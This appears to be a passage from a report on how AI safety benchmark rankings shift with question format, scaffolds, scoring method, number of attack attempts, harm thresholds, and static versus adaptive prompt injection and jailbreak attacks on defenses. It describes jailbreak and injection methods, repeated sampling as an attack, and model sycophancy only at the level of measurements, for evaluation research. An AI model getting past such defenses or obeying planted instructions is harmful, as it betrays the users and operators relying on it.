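A safety benchmark can list possible answers or ask the model to write its own. Gringras, whose study produced the G coefficient of 0.251, compared the two formats on five models and 220 matched questions. The open-ended format raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. It lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 9.2 points.

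Both the question format and the scoring method changed, so either could have contributed to these shifts of roughly 5 to 20 points. Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient on every benchmark should have raised the MMLU score too, but this one had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on only some. The format may also matter because a question about sycophancy shows the model the flattering answer only when it is multiple-choice.

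The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model resisted agreeing with the user, with its rank in brackets. The first two columns come from the format comparison, which had 70 sycophancy questions. The last two come from a larger experiment with about 500 multiple-choice questions, which each model answered either directly or through a program that split the question into parts.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Direct | Split |
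|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 (2) | 75.0 (1) | 49.0 (1) | 32.2 (3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 (1) | 60.0 (2) | 42.5 (2) | 45.8 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 (3) | 48.6 (4) | 34.6 (3) | 30.4 (4) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 (4) | 53.6 (3) | 32.2 (4) | 33.4 (2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 (5) | 29.3 (5) | 11.0 (5) | 29.8 (5) |

Two of the ten pairs of models switch order between the formats, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in multiple choice and trails it by 15 in the open-ended version. The format may have reversed their order on these 70 questions, but GPT-5.2's multiple-choice lead does not carry over to the larger experiment, where Opus leads by 6.5 points when both models answer multiple-choice questions directly.

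On BBQ, the ranking of the five models mostly disappeared in the open-ended format. Scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice but from 97.5% to 100% in the open-ended version. With 120 responses per model, the highest and lowest open-ended scores differ by three responses.

### Splitting a question among sub-agents

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. Gringras compared asking models questions directly with running them in three scaffolds, using six models and 60,112 scored responses. One scaffold let the model use simple tools such as a calculator, and another had a second copy of the model criticize the first answer. These two each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. On sycophancy, the five models ranked in the same order under both scaffolds as they did when asked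 directly.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. In this scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, or sub-agents, answer these without seeing the original question, and a final call combines their answers. Many of the original questions were multiple choice, but the options rarely reached the sub-agents. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original prompts. These signs appeared in none of the 150 prompts to the first sub-agent, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

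This loss changed the order of the models. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus gave the most safe answers when asked directly, followed by GPT-5.2, Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama 4. With map-reduce, Llama moved up to third and DeepSeek fell to last, 42 answers behind Llama. Gringras then gave every sub-agent the options and a note to consider them. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety score for every model except Llama, which didn't improve. The models also returned to their original order, except that Llama stayed two answers ahead of DeepSeek. Because every sub-agent received both, the test can't separate the effect of the options from that of the note.

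For sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, while the average for the five models rose by only 0.4. Opus still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 38 points to 2.4, which is too small to rank the two models reliably with about 500 questions each.

The clearest reversal is between Opus and GPT-5.2. Opus leads by 6.5 points when the models are asked directly but trails by 13.6 with map-reduce, and chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point swing. Mistral also passes Opus and DeepSeek with map-reduce, but by 3 points or less. Three of the ten model pairs reverse, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.4.

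Opus may have done worse because of how it divided the questions into sub-questions. About half of its sets mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted agreeing with the user in 19% of the cases with such a mention and 46% of those without. The cases involve different questions, though, so the mentions may not be the cause. Gringras also notes that Opus helped build the test software, which could have favored it in ways that are hard to detect.

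### Searching for keywords

Testers can avoid the cost of a judge model by searching responses for stock refusal phrases. An early version of Gringras's paper used this method for XSTest and OR-Bench, and the October 2026 version compares the results with a judge model's. Over 11,622 responses, the two methods had a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second judge model agreed with the first much more closely (kappa of 0.86 on a sample).

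The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. It scored DeepSeek 14.2 points worse on borderline requests under map-reduce, while the judge scored it 3.6 points better. It also put the sub-agents' information leak rate at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% according to the judge. One likely reason is that a model inside a scaffold often explains its refusal at length, and the keyword method misclassifies this as partial compliance.

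These errors concern the effect of a scaffold, so they don't show two models switching ranks. But the same kind of error could easily reverse the order of two models if one gives long explanations and the other refuses in a single stock sentence. Simple rules for reading multiple-choice answers can also fail. A bug in one such rule produced a false 48-point gap in factual recall, and Gringras found the error by reading responses next to their scores.

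### Should an unusual configuration count against a ranking?

A developer whose model drops from first to last under one odd configuration can fairly object that nobody tests models that way if the configuration doesn't work. Qwen3.6's missing answers on RedSage-Bench, for example, are not evidence about the model, so a tester should fix the software and discard the old ranking.

The reversals on CrowS-Pairs are similarly weak, because they disappear when the step-by-step prompt is left out. CrowS-Pairs uses only likelihoods, so the model never writes the reasoning that the prompt is meant to produce, and there is little reason to let that combination overturn a ranking. But testers need to apply such exclusions without regard to which model benefits, or they could discard every configuration in which their preferred model loses.

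How much a rare but working configuration matters depends on how people will use the model. Li and colleagues classified settings by their precedent in benchmarks and test software, not by how common they are in products. They count step-by-step reasoning among the less standard settings, though many current models reason before they answer. Likelihood scoring is standard, but chatbot users see only written text. The perfectly stable order on TruthfulQA under likelihood scoring is therefore of limited value to someone choosing a chatbot, especially since Yi went from last to first when it was scored on its written answers.

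Map-reduce is also an unusual way to run a sycophancy test. A company that offers a model through a plain chat window can ignore the map-reduce result and prefer Opus to GPT-5.2, at least on these questions. A company whose product splits requests among sub-agents should give the map-reduce result more weight than the direct one, preferably after repeating the test with its own software.

How much a rare configuration matters also depends on how broad the claim is. The map-reduce result is compatible with the claim that Opus resists flattery better than GPT-5.2 when asked directly, but it contradicts the broader claim that Opus is less sycophantic than GPT-5.2, which implies that the order holds however someone runs the models.

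Rejecting a broad claim because of a single reversal may be too strict, since anyone who tries enough configurations will eventually find one. It is more useful to measure how many configurations reverse the order and by how much. But the reversal rate is not the probability that a real tester would get the opposite result, because it gives every configuration equal weight and Li and colleagues don't claim that their selection is representative of what testers do.

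Excluding the unusual settings would not have made most of these rankings consistent. Among the standard configurations, the highest reversal rate was still 0.407 on both TruthfulQA and BBQ, and on ToxiGen and XSTest it was higher than with all settings included. For the most disputed pair on TruthfulQA, 11 of the 27 standard configurations ranked the two models in the opposite order from the majority, so a developer of either model could have published a favorable comparison using only standard settings.

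## How do the number of attempts and the harm threshold change the order?

A tester who has settled on the prompts, the judge and the software must still choose how many times to try each harmful request and how harmful a response must be before it counts. Two testers who differ only in these choices can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a certain request with probability p each time someone asks. The chance that it gives a safe response is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it does so K times in a row is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one harmful response is:

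P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Some requests are harder to refuse than others, so each of a test's n requests has its own probability, pᵢ. The expected attack success rate with K attempts is the average over requests:

ASR(K) = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

Suppose model A fails 2% of the time on every request. Model B fails 90% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest.

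| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.0% | A |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.0% | A |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10.0% | B |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% | B |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% | B |

B's rate can't go above 10%, because it always refuses the other 90% of requests, however many attempts are made. A has a small chance of answering any request, so its rate keeps rising with more attempts. Both rankings are correct, because a test with one attempt estimates the share of conversations that go wrong, while a test with 100 estimates the share of requests that a persistent person can get answered.

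Repeated attempts can also lower the success rate if an attack has to work repeatedly to count. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, points out that the rate can drop sharply when an attack has to hold up over ten evaluations instead of one, because this removes lucky successes. If a test counted a request only when all ten attempts worked, A would score almost zero and B 3.5%, so A would look safer again.

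Real models are less uniform than A. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. Either some targets were much harder to break than others, or later attempts resembled earlier ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, stresses the second possibility. Near-copies of one attack, independent variations and attacks that adapt to the model produce different curves of success against attempts, so the curve depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

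### The best of 392 against a single try

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The new method sampled eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring model then selected the most harmful of the 392 responses. The older method refined its prompt over 500 steps but got only one response to the final version. The success rate was 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the older one, and the original study concluded that the new method was more effective.

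That conclusion doesn't follow, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have scored the older method on the best of 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts.

Another study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of asking once. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They asked Llama 2 7B the same plain requests 50 times at a high temperature, and the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88 on that model, and many of the others were below 0.6. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but plain repetition would probably have ranked near the top.

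High temperature helped repeated attempts by changing which requests could succeed. In a related experiment, the one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 responses kept rising with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each attempt becomes a larger one over 49 attempts. For a given one-attempt rate, the rate over many attempts is highest when the risk is spread evenly across requests.

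Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful responses when asked each of 50 plain requests once. With 100 responses to each request, the success rate was between 50% and 100%, depending on the judge, and one of the researchers, reading informally, estimated it at about 42%.

Two attacks on another model, Vicuna, also switched order when both were limited to five responses per request. Originally, an attack that wraps the request in a story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while one that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. With the five-response limit, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. Part of the change may come from how the rewording attack searches, because it went from five starting points to one. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, so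 they don't claim that the difference would recur.

### Do published rankings of models reverse?

Few developers publish enough data to show whether the order changes. VentureBeat compared 2026 safety documents and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

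Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark of 1,130 fixed prompt injection attacks, in which three models kept the same order when the number of attempts rose from 1 to 15. With one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0%, 5.5% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. This difference could only have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rates relative to those of the Claude models.

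The card also describes tests in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. It gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The two measures rank a few pairs of models differently, including this pair. All four results come from tests with a filter that checks incoming material for planted instructions.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
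|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8, without thinking | 3.75% | 9 of 14 |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 3.82% | 7 of 14 |

The coding results resemble those of models A and B. Sonnet had about seven successes across five scenarios, while Opus 5 had about 14 across four. But these tests are weak examples of a reversal, because the two models differ by only one scenario in the coding test and by about two successes in 2,800 attempts in the computer-use test.

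Attacks on the same model can succeed at nearly the same rate per attempt but in very different shares of scenarios. Without the filter, attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% in computer use. In coding, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, while in computer use all the successes came from one of 14 scenarios.

The Gray Swan weapons lists give only the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so they can't rule out a different order with more attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% chance on the chemical list were the same for every request, 50 independent attempts would succeed on about half of the requests. If Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% came entirely from 6% of requests that nearly always succeed, its rate would never exceed 6%. Nothing suggests that the two models actually differ in this way.

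### Measuring the cost of a break

A tester can measure the cost of a successful attack instead of fixing the number of attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, estimates the price of finding a universal jailbreak. The report defines a universal jailbreak as one attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

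In a random search, they combined known techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. An attack first had to succeed on half of eight requests in a field, then on half of another 24, and finally on three quarters of all 72. The prices in the table are for the random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
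|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Grok ranks below Gemini under both searches, but the gap is smaller for expert attacks. Random attacks were 3.5 times as likely to work on Grok as on Gemini, and expert attacks were 1.7 times as likely. Timm and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the cost, which changed the estimates but not the ranking.

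The $14,000 is a lower bound because the search found no attack that worked on the two strongest models, so it can't rank one above the other. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

The 75% requirement is also a threshold, and the automatic judges make it stricter. In a sample, they missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified, so an attack that worked on 90% of requests might score only about 69% and fail the requirement. The miss rates were similar for Gemini (24.7%) and an earlier Grok model (23.0%), so missed successes probably don't explain why Grok ranks lower.

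A single price can also hide differences between fields. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break overall, and in hacking the price was only $24. But no expert attack for biological weapons was universal against it, compared with ten against its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure how much computation an attack needs, and this reverses the order of two models ranked by success rate. They attacked open-weight models with a method that uses a model's internal calculations to refine a prompt. After ten steps, it had succeeded on 67% of requests against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and 73% against Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen3-4B-SafeRL looks safer. But reaching a 50% success rate took 189 trillion operations against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and 400 trillion against Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen2.5-7B looks safer by computation. Both gaps are well outside the 95% margins of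 error.

Model size explains much of this. Qwen2.5-7B has nearly twice as many parameters, so each step of an attack on it takes nearly twice as much computation. The extra computation is a real obstacle for an attacker with limited computing power, but it isn't evidence that the larger model is better at refusing, so a ranking by total computation partly measures how much computation each model needs to run.

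The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how long an expert needs to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A ranking by hours therefore depends on the kind of harm tested.

### How bad a response has to be

The success rates so far count each response as either harmful or not, but many judges first grade the response and then apply a cut-off. Suppose a judge grades responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (detailed and dangerous). Model C's responses get a 3 on 20% of requests and a 5 on 1%. Model D's responses get a 3 on 5% of requests and a 5 on another 5%. All other responses from both models get a 1 or a 2.

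| Lowest grade that counts as harm | Model C | Model D | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 10% | D |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | C |

A tester could weight each grade instead of using a cut-off. If a grade 5 response is w times as bad as a grade 3 response, C scores 20 + w and D scores 5 + 5w. They tie when w is 3.75, so C is safer for anyone who thinks a grade 5 response is at least four times as bad. No cut-off could reverse the order if one model had fewer responses at or above every grade. Readers can check whether that is true only if the tester publishes the share of responses at each grade.

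One of the judges that Nguyen and colleagues used shows where a cut-off can fall in practice. It rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) a response is, each from 1 to 5, and calculates:

score = (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores zero, and any score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack. A response that the judge rates 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count, but one rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and does. The attack success rate for a model that often gives vague, middling answers could therefore be low or high depending on a one-point difference in the judge's ratings.

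The cut-off and the number of attempts can also interact. With one attempt, C looks safer than D at grade 5, with a rate of 1% against 5%. But if every request has a 1% chance of getting a grade 5 response from C on each attempt, 100 independent attempts would get one for 63% of requests. If D always gives such a response to one request in 20 and never to the others, its rate stays at 5%, and D looks safer at 100 attempts.

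### When a score becomes a pass or a fail

Buyers and regulators may also set a threshold for the overall score, such as 70% safe answers. Li and colleagues, who tested three models under up to 48 configurations, calculate how often such a verdict depends on the configuration. If a model passes under a share p of n configurations, the chance that two different configurations give opposite verdicts is:

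flip rate = 2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

The formula comes from counting pairs. Of the n configurations, np pass and n(1 − p) fail, so np × n(1 − p) pairs contain one of each. Dividing by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives the flip rate.

The number of disagreeing pairs is the number of passes times the number of failures, so the rate is highest when half the configurations pass. With 48 configurations, an even split gives 24 × 24 = 576 disagreeing pairs out of 1,128, or 51%. If 43 pass and five fail, the number is 215, or 19%. If all 48 pass, the rate is zero.

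A model with a stable score can still have a high flip rate if the score is near the threshold. At a threshold of 70%, a model that scores between 69% and 71% could have a flip rate of 51%, while one that scores between 10% and 45% varies more but always fails. Li and colleagues use 50% and 70% as example thresholds, and a model's flip rate can be very different at each.

Verdicts can change without the order changing. If a stricter prompt lowers two models' scores by ten points each, both may go from pass to fail while their order stays the same. A threshold can also make a trivial difference look important. If the passing score is 70%, a model that scores 70.1% passes and one that scores 69.9% fails.

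### Choosing numbers to match the harm

The one-attempt rate is the natural measure for casual users, who mostly ask once and take the answer they get. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of harmful responses. For a million requests like those in the first example, the expected number is 20,000 from model A and 90,000 from model B. The harm threshold should be fairly low for these users, since a vague but wrong answer about medication can hurt someone who trusts it.

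Measuring success with one attempt per target can also be right for a deliberate attack. Anthropic notes that a single instruction planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker who reaches thousands of agents this way doesn't need to succeed against any particular one.

A determined attacker who wants one particular answer will keep trying, so the rate at a high attempt count or the cost of a break is more informative. The right count depends on the service. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. A provider that suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests has some reason to look at the rate for ten attempts, unless attackers can easily open new accounts. Attackers can run an open-weight model themselves, so no provider counts their attempts. The harm threshold can be higher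 for a determined attacker than for casual users, because a vague answer is of little use to the attacker.

For catastrophic harm, an average over requests is a poor guide because one success could be enough. A high harm threshold, though it seems natural here, could miss an attacker who assembles a plan from many moderately useful answers. FAR.AI's measure partly addresses this by requiring an attack to work across most of a field. Someone building a weapon would probably need many answers and would also have to tell the correct ones from the wrong ones. A success rate for the best of 100 responses does not measure whether they can do this.

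An attack success rate of zero in testing still leaves some risk. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 public attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through.

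## Do defenses and training fixes keep their order under a different test?

Repeating attacks from a fixed collection simulates a persistent attacker, but a real one can also watch what a defense blocks and revise the next attempt. This matters for rankings because developers can study the public collections before building a defense, and may end up with one that recognizes those attacks and little else. Similarly, training a model to behave better may raise its test score without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

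### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

A static attack uses the same texts against every defense, while an adaptive attack revises each attempt based on the outcome of the last. Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoDojo* that designers of prompt injection defenses report strong protection but mostly test on fixed, hand-written attacks.

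*The attacker moves second*, by Nasr and colleagues (October 2025), changed expectations about defenses. It tested them against attackers who had full knowledge of each defense and ample resources, including feedback from human experts. According to Ma and colleagues, the attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most variants of the defenses that change the prompt or filter incoming text. This shows that the defenses can fail, but it gives little basis for ranking them, since any two that let through more than 90% of attacks differ by less than ten points and are both too weak for most buyers.

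*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers limited budgets, which left more room for the defenses to differ. It tested seven existing defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. Spotlighting and Sandwiching change how the prompt presents outside text. PromptGuard and PIGuard screen that text with a classifier. DataSentinel and MELON run a hidden check on the agent's behaviour, and MetaSecAlign retrains the model itself.

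The static test had five families of attack and 420 cases, while the adaptive test had six attacks and 40 cases. For each defense, the researchers took the highest attack success rate that any attack reached. With the agent running on Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates over the seven defenses rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

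The table shows results for Qwen3-4B in percent, with each defense's rank in brackets. The first two columns average over all the attacks of each type, and the last two give results for the most successful attack.

| Defense | Static, average | Adaptive, average | Static, highest | Adaptive, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3 (1) | 33.8 (7) | 5.7 (2) | 50.0 (4, tied) |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5 (2) | 12.5 (1) | 4.5 (1) | 25.0 (1) |
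| MELON | 3.9 (3) | 20.8 (3) | 6.0 (3) | 30.0 (3) |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 (4) | 27.9 (4, tied) | 31.2 (5) | 57.5 (7) |
| Sandwiching | 17.1 (5) | 16.3 (2) | 25.5 (4) | 27.5 (2) |
| DataSentinel | 23.4 (6) | 27.9 (4, tied) | 33.6 (6) | 50.0 (4, tied) |
| Spotlighting | 29.1 (7) | 28.3 (6) | 45.7 (7) | 52.5 (6) |

### A general decline and a change of order

The rise from 21.7% to 41.8% doesn't by itself show whether the defenses changed order. By highest attack success rate, all seven did worse against adaptive attacks, but MetaSecAlign, MELON, DataSentinel and Spotlighting kept the same order among themselves. A buyer choosing among those four on the static results would have overestimated the protection but still picked the best of them.

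PIGuard and Sandwiching switched order when the attacks were adaptive instead of static. On average, static attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time against PIGuard and 17.1% against Sandwiching, while adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time against PIGuard and 16.3% against Sandwiching. The order also reverses when the defenses are ranked by highest attack success rate instead of the average, and it reverses on Llama too. A buyer who relied on the static test would have chosen the weaker of the two defenses against an adaptive attacker.

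Across all seven defenses, Spearman's rho between the static and adaptive averages is 0.11 on Qwen and −0.07 on Llama, so the static ranking barely predicts the adaptive one. Most of the disagreement comes from PIGuard, which falls from first to last on both models. On Qwen, eight of the 21 pairs of defenses swap order, and six of those include PIGuard. Without PIGuard, rho would be 0.78 on Qwen and 0.49 on Llama.

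Rho also depends on how the tester combines the attacks. On Qwen, it is 0.68 using the highest ASR across attacks and 0.11 using the average. The highest ASR is the more natural measure for a determined attacker, who can try several methods and settle on the one that works. The average better reflects how broadly a defense works, but it depends on which attacks the tester included.

The adaptive test has two weaknesses. Its 40 cases are all ones where the undefended agent was already known to be vulnerable, so some of the general rise in attack success could come from harder cases rather than from the adaptive attacks. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have separated the two effects. The sample is also small. PromptGuard, DataSentinel and Spotlighting are within half a point of each other on the adaptive average, a difference of one successful attack out of 240. The gap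 between PIGuard and Sandwiching is 42 attacks.

### A second comparison with more stable ranks

Ma and colleagues also built on AgentDojo. They had a language model revise an attack over six rounds, with only its success or failure as feedback, and compared the result with one static attack from the benchmark. Four of the ten defenses they tested (Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE) restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognize planted instructions. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack.

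| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
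| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

The ten defenses rank similarly under the static and adaptive attacks, with a rho of 0.83. PIGuard is again the main exception, falling from joint first to sixth. Without it, rho would be 0.97. Without ROPE, rho is 0.92 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.52 on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On DeepSeek, DataFilter and PIGuard both did better than a simple prompt reminder under the static attack but worse under the adaptive one.

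The two studies therefore agree that PIGuard's static score is misleading, but they disagree about how far its rank falls, partly because of the other defenses in each comparison. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeed at least 40% of the time against three defenses, so PIGuard still ranks above them at 28%. Including such weak defenses raises the rank correlation without making the static test any better at choosing between the good ones. CaMeL and PIGuard tied for first at 0.0% under the static attack, and only the adaptive attack separated them.

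A static test can also fail to rank defenses because the model already resists the attack on its own. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defense. Seven of the defenses reduced that rate to zero, including Spotlighting and PromptGuard, which gave GPT-4o-mini little protection.

Some adaptive scores are lower than the static ones, mostly for weak defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against the reminder defense fell from 45.0% with static attacks to 29.6% with adaptive ones. To isolate what adaptation adds, Ma and colleagues required each adaptive attack to be a new text, so their procedure could not fall back on the original when the original worked better. A real attacker can use whichever text succeeds more often, so the lower scores don't mean that an attacker does worse by adapting.

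It is therefore safer to rank each defense by at least the higher of its two scores. This removes one apparent reversal on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where PromptGuard looked slightly better than the reminder under the static attack (41.9% against 45.0%) and slightly worse under the adaptive one (30.1% against 29.6%). With the higher score for each, PromptGuard stays ahead. PIGuard still falls on GPT-4o-mini, because its higher score is the adaptive one.

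The gap between two defenses can also depend on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on this basis, from requests that state exactly what to do to requests that tell the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds in a document. Under adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini, ProtectAI and Progent had similar attack success rates on the fully specified requests, at 3.9% and 3.1%. On the most open requests, the rates were 45.8% and 8.3%. Only 24 of the 389 attack cases were of this open kind, so they have little influence on the overall score. A company whose users often make such requests should give them more weight.

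### Which adaptive attack

Two adaptive attacks with the same budget can rank defenses differently. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same budget as their own. The best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time against DataFilter and 18.1% against PIGuard, which makes DataFilter look much safer. Their own attack succeeded 33.4% of the time against DataFilter and 28.0% against PIGuard, which makes PIGuard look safer. Giving the attacker more information doesn't always make the test harder. When the researchers told the attacking model why its attempts had failed, its success rate against PIGuard fell from 28.0% to 23.4%.

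*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disagreement for jailbreaks. It tested four existing defenses on HarmBench, with a fixed set of adversarial prompts and with two adaptive attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming. The table gives the attack success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with ranks in brackets.

| Defense | Fixed prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
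| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% (1) | 97.9% (4) | 39.9% (2) |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% (2) | 93.4% (3) | 35.2% (1) |
| DRIFT | 16.6% (3) | 79.7% (1) | 50.7% (4) |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% (4) | 87.8% (2) | 47.4% (3) |

Five of the six pairs change order between the fixed prompts and AutoDAN-Turbo, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.67. Between the fixed prompts and X-Teaming, tau is 0.33. The two adaptive attacks also disagree with each other on five of the six pairs, so adaptive testing doesn't produce a single ranking any more than static testing does.

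But some of these ranks mean very little. Without a defense, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98% of the time and X-Teaming 50%. Llama Guard made practically no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo, which still succeeded 97.9% of the time, and neither did DRIFT against X-Teaming, which succeeded 50.7% of the time. DRIFT ranked first against AutoDAN-Turbo but still let through four attacks in five.

The disagreement also didn't recur on the two other models that Le and colleagues tested. On GLM-5.2, SafeHarbor ranked first under both adaptive attacks, followed by DRIFT, Llama Guard and GuardAgent. On Kimi K3, the order was again the same under both attacks, but with Llama Guard ahead of DRIFT. Two unrelated rankings of four defenses would match one time in 24, so two matches are fairly good evidence that the order holds across these attacks on these models. A buyer could choose SafeHarbor with some confidence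 for GLM or Kimi, but for DeepSeek would first have to decide which attack is more realistic.

Le and colleagues and He and colleagues also each proposed a new defense, which had a lower ASR than the existing ones in these comparisons. Le and colleagues' defense writes rules from past failures and came first in every column of the table above. He and colleagues' defense, RETA, trains a model to check each action against the user's request. It had the lowest average ASR under both static and adaptive attacks, and including it would raise rho on Qwen from 0.11 to 0.41. These may well be better defenses, but their designers also chose the attacks and budgets, so a test by someone else would be stronger evidence.

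Defenses that don't depend on recognizing an attack have held up better so far. CaMeL's ASR was at most 1.8% on all five models under either type of attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a hard-coded output filter leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks, while the defenses that relied on the model broke. That test is weaker than it sounds because the filter and the scoring rule both searched for the exact text of the secrets, so the scoring rule would have missed any disguised secret that the filter missed.

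### The most secure defense is not always the best

Because a defense could reduce ASR to zero by blocking everything, researchers also report clean utility and utility under attack, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still does what the user asked. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so high utility under attack doesn't mean the attack failed.

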